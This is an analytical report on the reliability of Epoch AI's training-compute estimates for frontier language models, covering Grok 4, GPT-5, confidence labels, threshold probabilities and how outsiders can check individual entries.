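The geometric midpoint of the lowest and highest totals is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. All three are well below the 2 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5 from the hardware evidence. But the highest exceeds the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP given for GPT-4.5 in Epoch's mid-2025 list. The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore much safer if the list's figure is too low.

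The comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Grok 4

Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, which it extrapolated from Grok-3. Together the two figures imply a utilization:

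1. 246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak
2. 5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.8 × 10^26 = 57%

That utilization is higher than in any of the measured runs, and reinforcement learning should have lowered it. Training partly in 8 bits would explain it, since 5 × 10^26 FLOP is only 29% of the H100's 8-bit peak over the same hours, but xAI hasn't said what precision it used. At 40% utilization, 246 million H100-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's other figures for Grok 4, such as a cost of $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, can't show which total is right, because Epoch calculated them from the same hours.

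xAI did disclose one ratio. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's statement that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A slide at the launch indicated that pre-training took the same amount for both. If both statements hold, everything depends on how large the reinforcement learning was in Grok-3. Starting from Epoch's total of 4.6 × 10^26 for that model, a share of 1% of pre-training would put Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, which matches Epoch's figure. A share of 10% would put it at 8.4 × 10^26.

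Another calculation assumes three months of pre-training on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, then three months of reinforcement learning on the same chips at about a third of that utilization. This gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, or about 4 × 10^26 in total. That total is a fifth below Epoch's, but the training would take about 430 million H100-hours, three quarters more than Epoch's estimate. Chip-hours are therefore a less reliable guide to FLOP when a developer does more reinforcement learning.

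Transformer reports a suggestion that an xAI run reached 10^27 FLOP, but calls it dubious. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 depends on its figure for Grok-3, which is probably too high, so about 4 × 10^26 FLOP seems a better guess.

### Models from 2026

The Epoch page that names Grok 4 as the largest known training run also lists a dataset launched in September 2026, so someone edited the page that month or later. But its count of models was already out of date, and the claim about Grok 4 may be too.

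Other evidence points to a gap. Epoch AI wrote in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it has "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of model capability. Epoch's *Our latest work* lists ten publications from 4 November to 3 December 2026, including a test of both models on real work tasks, but none is about training compute.

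Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Either growth slowed or it continued where outsiders couldn't see it, and the database isn't enough to tell which. A slowdown is credible, since Josh You of Epoch told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. But a shortage of chips would be a weak explanation for a slowdown by 2026. A tenth of the computing power that Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

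### Company-level estimates

Epoch AI has more recent evidence about companies than about models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100, or 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
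| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the best supported because OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its total capacity over time, which it reported as electrical power. It gave 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into chips. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that OpenAI bought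 these chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, so its estimate falls between the two. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to that estimate.

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had a motive to understate a rival's size, and Epoch widens the interval around its estimate to allow for error. For Google and Meta, the difficulty is separating each AI laboratory from its parent company's advertising and cloud businesses.

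None of these totals can be broken down by model. About half of OpenAI's 2025 total went to inference, which means running finished models for users, and the other half went to research and development, where final training runs are a small part. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, compared with 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These shares are uncertain. For example, about 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million.

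A rough division of OpenAI's computing capacity among its uses reveals little about any one model's training compute. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it averaged about 900,000. At the 16-bit peak, that many H100s perform 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If half of that capacity went to research, 10–23% of the research share went to final training runs, and utilization was 35%, the year's final runs used between 5 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in total. One model could have used most of that total, or many could have shared it.

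### Unreleased models

Epoch can only record a model that somebody has announced. It added Llama 4 Behemoth while the model was still in training because Meta had already described it. Epoch also records released models with a delay, since training ends some time before publication.

In its 2025 forecast, Epoch thought the largest models at any given time would probably be publicly known. That assumption was fair when companies trained their biggest models to sell them, but it is less safe now that some companies use models internally without releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that public and official knowledge of such systems is especially limited, although some regulators may receive confidential reports about them. The company-level totals include the chips used to train and run these models, but don't separate those chips from the ones used for experiments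 or for serving customers. If a developer had trained a model ten times the size of Grok 4 and kept it for its own researchers, Epoch's page could still correctly list Grok 4 as the largest known run.

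## What the confidence labels mean

Epoch's figure for Llama 3.1-405B comes from published parameter and token counts, while its figure for Grok 4 comes from vague company statements. In the compute column, the two look equally solid. To show users the difference, Epoch AI gives most entries a confidence label. Each of the three main labels stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

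| Label | Largest error within the interval | Interval for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times too high or too low | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Because the error can go either way, the top of a Speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

Epoch AI is less careful on the database's front page, where it describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x" without mentioning the one in ten that should fall outside that range. Its graphs mark Speculative models with a small question mark but not Likely models, even though estimates for those can be off by a factor of ten.

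### One label for three values

The label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together, and it describes the least certain of them, which is usually compute. Empty fields don't count, so adding a rough guess at a model's dataset size can lower its label even though the evidence about compute hasn't changed.

In November 2026, 3,535 of the 3,731 models had a label, but only 1,429 had a compute figure, so at least 2,106 labels did not refer to a compute figure. Some of these labels are statuses without an interval, such as "Unverified", which Epoch AI's older guide defines as an entry that the database manager has not yet reviewed. But a table of language models that Epoch AI published in 2026 labels Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "Confident" without giving a compute figure for it. That label has no estimate to describe unless the full entry has a parameter count or a dataset size.

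### How Epoch assigns a label

Epoch AI's rules depend on what its staff had to assume:

- An entry is Confident if the developer reported all three values, or if staff could calculate them from reported inputs without assumptions.
- If staff had to assume something, the label depends on how far off the assumption could be. A guess at utilization within the usual 30–50% range still counts as Confident.
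- Further ambiguity can make an entry Likely. For MedBERT, the unreported precision and use of tensor cores could change the estimate by a factor of four.
- An entry is usually Speculative if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for inputs that the developer didn't report, such as hardware and training time.

These examples fit the numerical widths, since a factor of four is more than Confident allows but within the range for Likely. The rules don't cover how to combine several uncertain inputs. When independent errors multiply, they partly offset each other, because some are too high and others too low. Two inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 give a product that is uncertain by a factor of 4.7, and four such inputs give a factor of 9. It would take about ten to reach the Speculative factor of 31. Few estimates have that many inputs, so the Speculative interval is probably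 wider than necessary for most entries.

The numerical definitions are also newer than many of the entries. Before June 2024, Epoch AI defined the labels by the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the error. Confident meant that the developers "or other relevant sources" had reported every input, Likely meant that staff had made some assumptions but had most of the key information, and Speculative meant that an estimate used several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI's changelog dates the switch to 19 June 2024 but doesn't mention relabelling existing entries, so some older labels may still have their original meaning.

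### GPT-4 and Grok-3

*Compute-intensive models*, a snapshot of the database from early 2025, lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with the label Speculative. Taken literally, the label gives a range of 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the low end is less compute than was used to train Llama 2-70B. The entry's own note gives a narrower range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within a factor of 2.6 of the estimate and would qualify as Confident.

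Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4's compute estimate as its example of a Speculative one, so the rule about the least certain value doesn't explain the mismatch. The label seems to reflect that the evidence came from secondhand reporting. By mid-2026, Epoch AI had changed the label to Likely without changing the figure, though the documentation still gave GPT-4 as its Speculative example.

Other Speculative entries have the same problem. The interval in the note for GPT-4o mini extends at most 2.8 times from the estimate. If the Grok 4 estimate were 31 times too low, the true figure would be 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take 200,000 H100s about six years at 40% utilization. For leading closed models, "Speculative" is best read as a warning about the evidence, and the notes are a better guide to the range.

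Grok-3's label, by contrast, seems too strong. The 2025 snapshot labels it Confident at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch's rules would suggest Likely at best, because the estimate relies on xAI's statements about relative scale and partly on the figure for GPT-4, which was Speculative at the time. The label fits the numerical definition better, since the alternative estimates in the section on hardware all fall within a factor of 2.2 of the entry.

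Epoch has since revised both the label and the figure, and its 2026 table lists Grok-3 as Likely at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-2 is still labeled Confident, although Epoch derived its figure from the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3, both of which are now labeled Likely. Even if the errors in those two estimates were independent, averaging them would narrow the uncertainty only to a factor of about 5.

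Users who need a range rather than a label may find one in the data. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database, lists fields for the lower and upper bounds on training compute, but Epoch's own field guide doesn't describe them.

### Are the intervals calibrated?

A set of 90% intervals is well calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. Epoch AI's documentation defines the intervals but reports no test of how often they contain the true value.

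In a leave-one-out test of benchmark imputation, five of the seven estimates were within a factor of 3 of the known compute, and all seven were within a factor of 5. On that evidence, Likely would be the right label for imputed figures. In the 2025 snapshot, Epoch labels most of them Speculative, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but labels those for GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4-Plus Unknown, although it used the same method.

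Some extra caution is reasonable, because the test covered only open models. Epoch's later revisions also include one change larger than any error in the test:

| Model | 2025 figure (FLOP) | 2026 figure (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.9 times higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 times lower |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 times lower |
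| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |

The new figure for GPT-4.5 is within the range of 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP implied by Epoch AI's estimates of the model's cluster and training time. But revisions like these are weak evidence about accuracy, because the newer figures are estimates too. An unchanged figure may only mean that nobody has found better evidence.

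A proper test of the labels would compare estimates with totals that developers disclosed later. The estimates and their labels would have to predate the disclosure, and anyone can preserve them by keeping old copies of the downloadable file, which Epoch AI updates daily. The disclosed total would have to cover the same training phases as Epoch's definition, and the developer would have to have measured it, not calculated it as Epoch does by multiplying parameters by tokens.

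The test would need many models for each label. If 18 out of 20 Confident intervals contained the true value, the observed rate would be 90%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A representative sample would also be hard to find, because the developers that eventually disclose their compute may not be typical of those that never do.

### The chance that a model exceeds a threshold

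With a label and an assumption about how errors are distributed, a reader can calculate the chance that a model exceeds a legal threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. The natural choice is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

For an estimate C, a threshold T and a label that allows an error of k times:

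σ = log₁₀(k) / 1.645

Chance of exceeding T = Φ(log₁₀(C/T) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude. The 1.645 appears because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

GPT-4's estimate is 2.1 times the threshold of 10^25, and log₁₀(2.1) is 0.32. If the estimate is Confident, σ is 0.29, so it is 1.11 standard deviations above the threshold and the chance is 87%. For Likely, σ is 0.61 and the chance is 70%. For Speculative, σ is 0.91 and the chance is 64%. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

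| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 × 10^24 (GPT-4o mini) | 32% | 41% | 44% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large) | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 98% | 83% | 74% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

A wider interval moves the chance that a model's training compute exceeds a threshold closer to 50%, lowering it for models with estimates above the threshold and raising it for those below. We can be 95% sure that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if its estimate is at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP when labeled Confident, 10^26 when labeled Likely, or 3.1 × 10^26 when labeled Speculative.

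These percentages are only as accurate as the labels. The chance that GPT-4's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP is about 90% if we use the interval in the model's note instead of its label.

The confidence label makes little difference when an estimate is close to the threshold. Epoch lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chance that its true training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is 48% if the estimate is Confident and 49% if it is Likely. It matters more that this figure leaves out post-training.

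Changing an estimate's confidence label can matter more than changing the estimate itself. Epoch AI described Grok-3 as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, labeled Confident, which gave a 99% chance that the true figure exceeded 10^26. Lowering the estimate to 3.5 × 10^26 reduces that chance to 97%, and also changing the label to Likely reduces it to 81%.

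### The list of models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and, separately, 22 that it could not confidently rule out. For some of the 22, the estimate's interval includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch had too little information to estimate compute, but the model's leaderboard rankings and its developer's resources suggested that it might exceed 10^25 FLOP.

The page's list includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, but not Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, so Epoch must have compiled it between those dates. The list is easy to mistake for a current count because the page mentions a database of over 3,700 models, a size reached only after June 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 table has at least three later models with estimates above 10^25 FLOP: Grok 4, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25.

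The list also uses different labels from the database. It marks nine models High-precision, 14 Low-precision and ten Speculative, but doesn't give the width of any interval. The labels can conflict. Doubao-pro, for example, is High-precision in the list but Speculative in the database.

Epoch put a model on the second list if it could not rule out that the model was above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The main list would be considerably shorter if it included only models that Epoch could rule out being below the threshold. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 11 would have an interval entirely above the threshold if every estimate were Confident. Only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would if every estimate were Likely, and only Grok-3 would if every estimate were Speculative.

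The total is more reliable than its individual entries. Adding up the 25 models' chances of being above the threshold gives an expected 21 above it if all the estimates are Confident, 18 if Likely and 17 if Speculative, so four to eight of them would probably be below it. Some of the 22 models that Epoch couldn't rule out would probably be above it, which would offset part or all of that overcount.

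### Growth trends

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the top five models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Random errors affect a growth rate much less than a single model's estimate, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out when a line is fitted to many points.

For example, suppose 60 models are spread evenly over six years and their training compute truly grows fivefold a year. If the only scatter came from independent errors as large as the Likely label allows, the fitted growth rate would have a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.9 times a year. The growth rate would be off by less than a fifth, even though each model's estimate could be off by a factor of ten. With Speculative errors, the interval would be 3.9 to 6.5.

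Errors that all the estimates share don't cancel out. If every figure were 30% too low, every total would also be 30% too low, though the growth rate would still be right. A bias that changes over time distorts the growth rate as well. Suppose the estimates were complete in 2020 but then missed a steadily growing share of the compute, reaching half in 2026, because outsiders can't count most reinforcement learning. If measured growth were fivefold a year, true growth would be 5.6-fold. Adding more models with the same bias would make the wrong growth rate look more precise.

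The usual statistical checks don't detect a bias shared across the data. For example, Epoch AI fitted a line to 38 models to estimate the trend in the length of training runs, and calculated a 90% interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line many times to random resamples of the same data. The spread of the results reflects random error, but every resample contains the same bias.

A few models can also share an error if their estimates depend on the same figure. Epoch's estimate for Grok-2 draws on its estimate for GPT-4, and Epoch used the Grok-2 figure as the upper bound for Grok-1.5. Inflection AI said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, assuming that the model used at least as much compute as its predecessor. If GPT-4's true figure were at the top of Epoch's interval,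 40% of it would be 1.8 × 10^25.

Shared errors matter less in comparisons between related models. Based on their labels alone, there is only a 54% chance that Grok 4 took more compute than GPT-4.5. The evidence that Grok 4 took more compute than Grok-3 is much stronger, because xAI indicated that Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training as Grok-3 and more reinforcement learning. An error in the pre-training figure would affect both models' estimates equally.

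Selecting the largest models can turn even random errors into a bias, because models with overestimated compute are more likely to make the top five than models with underestimated compute. In an extreme case, if ten models had all used the same compute and their estimates had errors of the size that "Likely" indicates, the highest estimate would typically be about nine times too high. Real models use different amounts of compute, so the effect on Epoch's trend should be much smaller. But leading developers disclose less than they did in 2020, and if errors for the largest models have grown as a result, the trend will overstate how fast training compute has increased.

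## Whether an outsider can check an entry

Verifying one of Epoch's compute figures requires checking that the arithmetic is right, that the entry matches its sources, and that the sources are accurate. Epoch publishes enough for outsiders to check the arithmetic of many entries and compare some with their sources. The accuracy of the sources is much harder to check, because usually only the developer has records of the training run.

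### What Epoch publishes

| Check | What Epoch publishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Notes, a field for the estimation method, notebooks with longer calculations | Only 1,690 of 3,731 models have notes |
| Sourcing | Links for 3,690 models, quotations in the notes, archived copies of some links | A link may lead to an announcement that doesn't contain the figure |
| Truth of the sources | A confidence label | Few entries have evidence from anyone but the developer |

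Anyone can download the whole database as a CSV file, a plain-text table. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, the file is synced daily. DataHub lists two useful columns missing from Epoch's field guide, one for archived links and one for the date each entry was last changed. DataHub also puts the file at about 21,000 entries, more than five times the real number. It may have counted lines of text instead of entries, since many abstracts and notes run over several lines.

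Some of the reasoning isn't in the file. In *Compute-intensive models*, the notes for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra link to online notebooks, those for Grok-2, Grok-3 and Mistral Large 2 link to Google documents, and the compute note for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only a link to a spreadsheet. Anyone who saves the CSV to check an estimate later will also need copies of these documents.

### Checking the arithmetic and the sources

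Most of the arithmetic is easy to repeat, and it is usually right. Comparing related entries is more revealing. Meta's three 70-billion-parameter models from 2024 all have the same operation count, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch averaged it with a hardware estimate each time:

| Model | H100-hours | Assumed utilization | Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Entry (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 6.4 million | 43% | 9.8 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
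| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.0 million | 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 million | 30% | 7.5 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 |

Each calculation is correct. But the inputs for Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3 differ only in the guess at utilization, which accounts for the whole 13% difference between the entries. Nobody would find this error by checking one entry at a time, though it is small and all three entries are reasonably labeled Confident.

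Fields within one entry can also conflict. For Nvidia's Cosmos video model, Epoch assumed that training took a fifth of the compute that 10,000 H100s could provide in three months, or 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The same entry gives a dataset of 9,000 trillion tokens. With the model's 14 billion parameters, the 6ND formula then gives 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Epoch's figure for Grok 4 and would have taken the 10,000 chips about six years. The token count comes from a statement about a whole suite of models and can't be the number this model processed. Epoch had marked the entry Unverified.

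Some digits in the compute estimates are not meaningful. The snapshot lists GPT-4o's compute as 3.810001 × 10^25 FLOP. According to a note on another model, Inflection-2, a similar stray digit came from Airtable, the software that holds the database.

To check an entry's sourcing, an outsider has to read the linked source. Epoch estimates 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP for Saudi Aramco's Metabrain AI, based on 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. But the news report that Epoch quotes refers to "seven trillion data points" drawn from 90 years of company history. Those data points may not be tokens, and the estimate is only 5% above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

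A source can also support an entry exactly and still be hard to verify. Google withheld the size of its 2023 model PaLM 2, but CNBC reported from leaked documents that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Epoch's estimate of 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP follows from these figures. An outsider can confirm that CNBC reported these figures, but not that the documents were accurate.

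### Doubao-pro

For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Epoch multiplied 6 by 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens to get 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The multiplication is right, but the parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese forum for investors, and the data volume seems to come from the same place. In its note, Epoch doesn't say who wrote the post or how they knew.

Even if the post is accurate, it doesn't quite support the entry. According to the note, ByteDance had scaled its models from 35 billion parameters to 800 billion, and versions with 500 billion and 800 billion were still in training. That passage doesn't identify Doubao-pro as the 500-billion version. With the same data, a 35-billion-parameter model would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and an 800-billion-parameter model 4.0 × 10^25.

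The token count needs further assumptions. The post gives the size of the data in terabytes, which Epoch's staff converted to tokens at about six bytes each. In the usual text encoding, six bytes hold two Chinese characters. If ByteDance's tokens averaged one and a half characters instead, the same files would contain a third more tokens. Epoch's staff also inferred that the data was probably all text. The database labels the entry Speculative, which seems right.

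### GLM-4 (0116)

GLM-4 (0116) is a closed model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released in January 2024. Epoch estimates its training compute as 6 × 200 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The figure of 200 billion parameters is a guess. Epoch reports in its note that it found no information about the parameter count, and that someone else had speculatively put it at 200 billion with "no source provided". The note's plain text introduces this estimate with "Over here" but gives no address for it. Epoch's other evidence is that the developer's paper, *ChatGLM* (2024), seemed to imply a larger model than earlier ones. The paper mentions models of up to 130 billion parameters that the company built before GLM-4 to work out its scaling laws. With 10 trillion training tokens, a 130-billion-parameter GLM-4 would have taken 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the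 model would need at least 167 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The published token count may not apply to this version of the model. The abstract of *ChatGLM*, from June 2024, says that the GLM-4 models had "to date" been trained on ten trillion tokens. The paper also says that the company post-trained the "first cutoff checkpoint", a saved state of the model, before releasing GLM-4 (0116) in January of that year. If pre-training continued after that checkpoint, the January model was trained on fewer than ten trillion tokens.

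Epoch AI also uses the 200-billion guess for a later version, GLM-4 (0520), so the match between the two entries isn't independent confirmation. In Epoch's own tests, the later version scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, two points below Llama 3-70B. Epoch estimates that Llama 3-70B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the two-point gap suggests about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-4 (0520). One noisy score can't rule out 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't support that figure either.

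The database labels its compute estimate for GLM-4 (0116) Likely. The interval implied by that label may be wide enough to contain the true value, but the estimate depends on an unsourced parameter count, so under Epoch's rules it seems to belong in the Speculative category.

### Why the list calls both "High-precision"

The labels above come from a copy of the database table saved on 17 November 2025, though its contents are probably older, since the newest of its largest models dates from February 2025. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives the same compute figures but labels both models High-precision. The list was still online in that form on 24 November 2026, but Epoch compiled it in mid-2025, so readers can't tell from it whether the database entries have changed since.

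The list gives the same justification for both, which is that Epoch estimated their compute from parameter count and dataset size. The label therefore seems to describe the method rather than the quality of the inputs. But the labeling isn't consistent, because Metabrain has the same justification and is labeled Low-precision.

Seven models in the list have estimates based on parameters and data. Excluding Doubao-pro, GLM-4 (0116) and Metabrain leaves four: Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. A reader who relied on the "High-precision" label alone would give an anonymous forum post the same weight as Meta's technical report.

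### How Epoch reviews its entries

The fullest description of Epoch's internal review is in its older guide, last edited in February 2024. Staff, contractors and volunteers could all submit models, and the database manager reviewed submissions from outside Epoch before adding them. Reviewers had a short checklist:

- Are the mandatory fields complete?
- Do the values seem reasonable, compared with similar models and with others from the same year?
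- Does the confidence label fit, and do the calculations follow the guidelines?

Epoch AI told reviewers to look for values that seemed blatantly wrong and to check a new contributor's entries more thoroughly, but said they were "not expected to fully replicate all of the work they review". The database manager was also to arrange periodic spot checks of existing entries.

This is a sensible way to maintain thousands of records with a small staff. It would catch a misplaced decimal point, but probably not an error of a factor of two or three. GLM-4's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP looks unremarkable beside GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, so it would pass a comparison with similar models whether or not the 200 billion figure was right. Requiring certain fields helps little, since only the model's name and publication date were mandatory.

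Staff who found a mistake could leave a comment on the cell, explaining their reasoning and ideally giving a better estimate. If nobody could supply a correct value, staff were to label the entry "Wrong". People outside Epoch could email corrections.

Only some of these practices appear in the current documentation:

| Practice | Older guide | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Notes giving evidence and reasoning | Yes | Yes |
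| Reporting mistakes by email | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer's checklist | Yes | Not described |
| Periodic spot checks | Yes | Not described |
| Public record of corrections to entries | Not described | Not described |

Epoch AI says in its overview that the documentation covers "auditing accuracy", but the page on recurring processes describes only adding models, updating citation counts and refreshing the files. Epoch AI says there that staff often add a compute estimate some time after creating an entry, but it doesn't say whether a second person checks the estimate. Epoch AI may still review entries as it did in 2024, but outsiders can't confirm that from what it publishes.

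### Corrections and independent re-estimates

Epoch AI's changelog records changes to the documentation, but not to the entries for individual models. The date of an entry's last change doesn't show what changed or why. To find a correction, an outsider has to compare saved copies of the data. Such a comparison shows that GPT-4.5's figure increased nearly sixfold.

Independent re-estimates are rare. One outside analyst estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, close to the 3.5 × 10^26 that Epoch later adopted, but there is no evidence that the analyst's work prompted the change. No independent re-estimate of Doubao-pro or GLM-4 (0116) is known. Some mistakes also go uncorrected for years. Epoch's worked example for the 2017 transformer still uses the wrong input width, which makes its result a quarter too low.

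Outsiders can also check Epoch's published analyses against the database. For a study of Chinese models, Epoch AI started with 2,361 models from a January 2025 snapshot and says it dropped those without a publication date or a compute figure, leaving 2,233. But by November 2026, the database had grown much larger and still had only 1,429 compute figures. Epoch may have deleted about 800 figures in between, but more likely the study misdescribes its filter. The code is on GitHub, so anyone with the snapshot could check which explanation is right. Epoch also says in the study that its team finds it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents, which may be why entries like GLM-4's are so thinly sourced.

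### Evidence that doesn't come from the developer

Outsiders can check a developer's benchmark scores by running the benchmark themselves. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond on leading models and found that most developers' reported scores agreed closely with its own results. Training compute has no equivalent test. Repeating the training of Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $53 million, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, and would require Meta's data. That developers report scores honestly is also weak evidence that they report compute honestly, because they know that others will rerun the benchmarks.

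Released weights are the best physical evidence. An outsider can use them to confirm the parameter count (N in the 6ND formula), including the number of active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, but not the number of training tokens (D), because the files are the same size whether the model was trained on one trillion tokens or twenty trillion.

Satellite images and power use give an upper limit on the compute of a training run at one site. Epoch AI uses satellite and permit data to track the computing capacity, power use and construction of large data centres. At 1,450 watts per H100, a 100-megawatt site could run about 69,000 of them. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they would perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run at that site could have used all of this compute or a hundredth of it, and a developer can also train at several sites.

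The database's column for training power draw is no use for checking an entry, because Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and by allowances for servers and cooling. If the chip count is wrong, the power figure will be wrong by the same proportion.

Financial filings give another limit. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development from mid-2024 to mid-2025. At the lowest price ($1.50 per chip-hour) and highest utilization (35%) in their ranges, that would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure covers every experiment and training run that Z.ai paid outside providers to host, so it is a very loose limit on any one model. But it leaves out computing on Z.ai's own hardware, and the period starts too late to include GLM-4 (0116).

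API prices and response speed are clues to a model's size. A larger model needs more arithmetic and memory traffic for each token it writes, so it tends to be slower and more expensive to run. But price also depends on the developer's profit margin, and speed on how many chips share the work. Epoch noted that GPT-4o cost half as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, but rightly left its parameter count blank. Price and speed also reveal little about the number of training tokens.

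### How an understated token count could go unnoticed

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and releases the weights, but reports only 10 trillion tokens, either to stay below a threshold or to make its methods look more efficient. The true training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch would calculate 6.0 × 10^24. It would probably label the entry Confident, because the developer had reported both inputs.

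The available checks would not expose the difference:

| Evidence | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|
| Released weights | 100 billion parameters, as reported |
| Benchmark scores | An estimate about twice the reported compute, when the method's average error is a factor of 2.2 |
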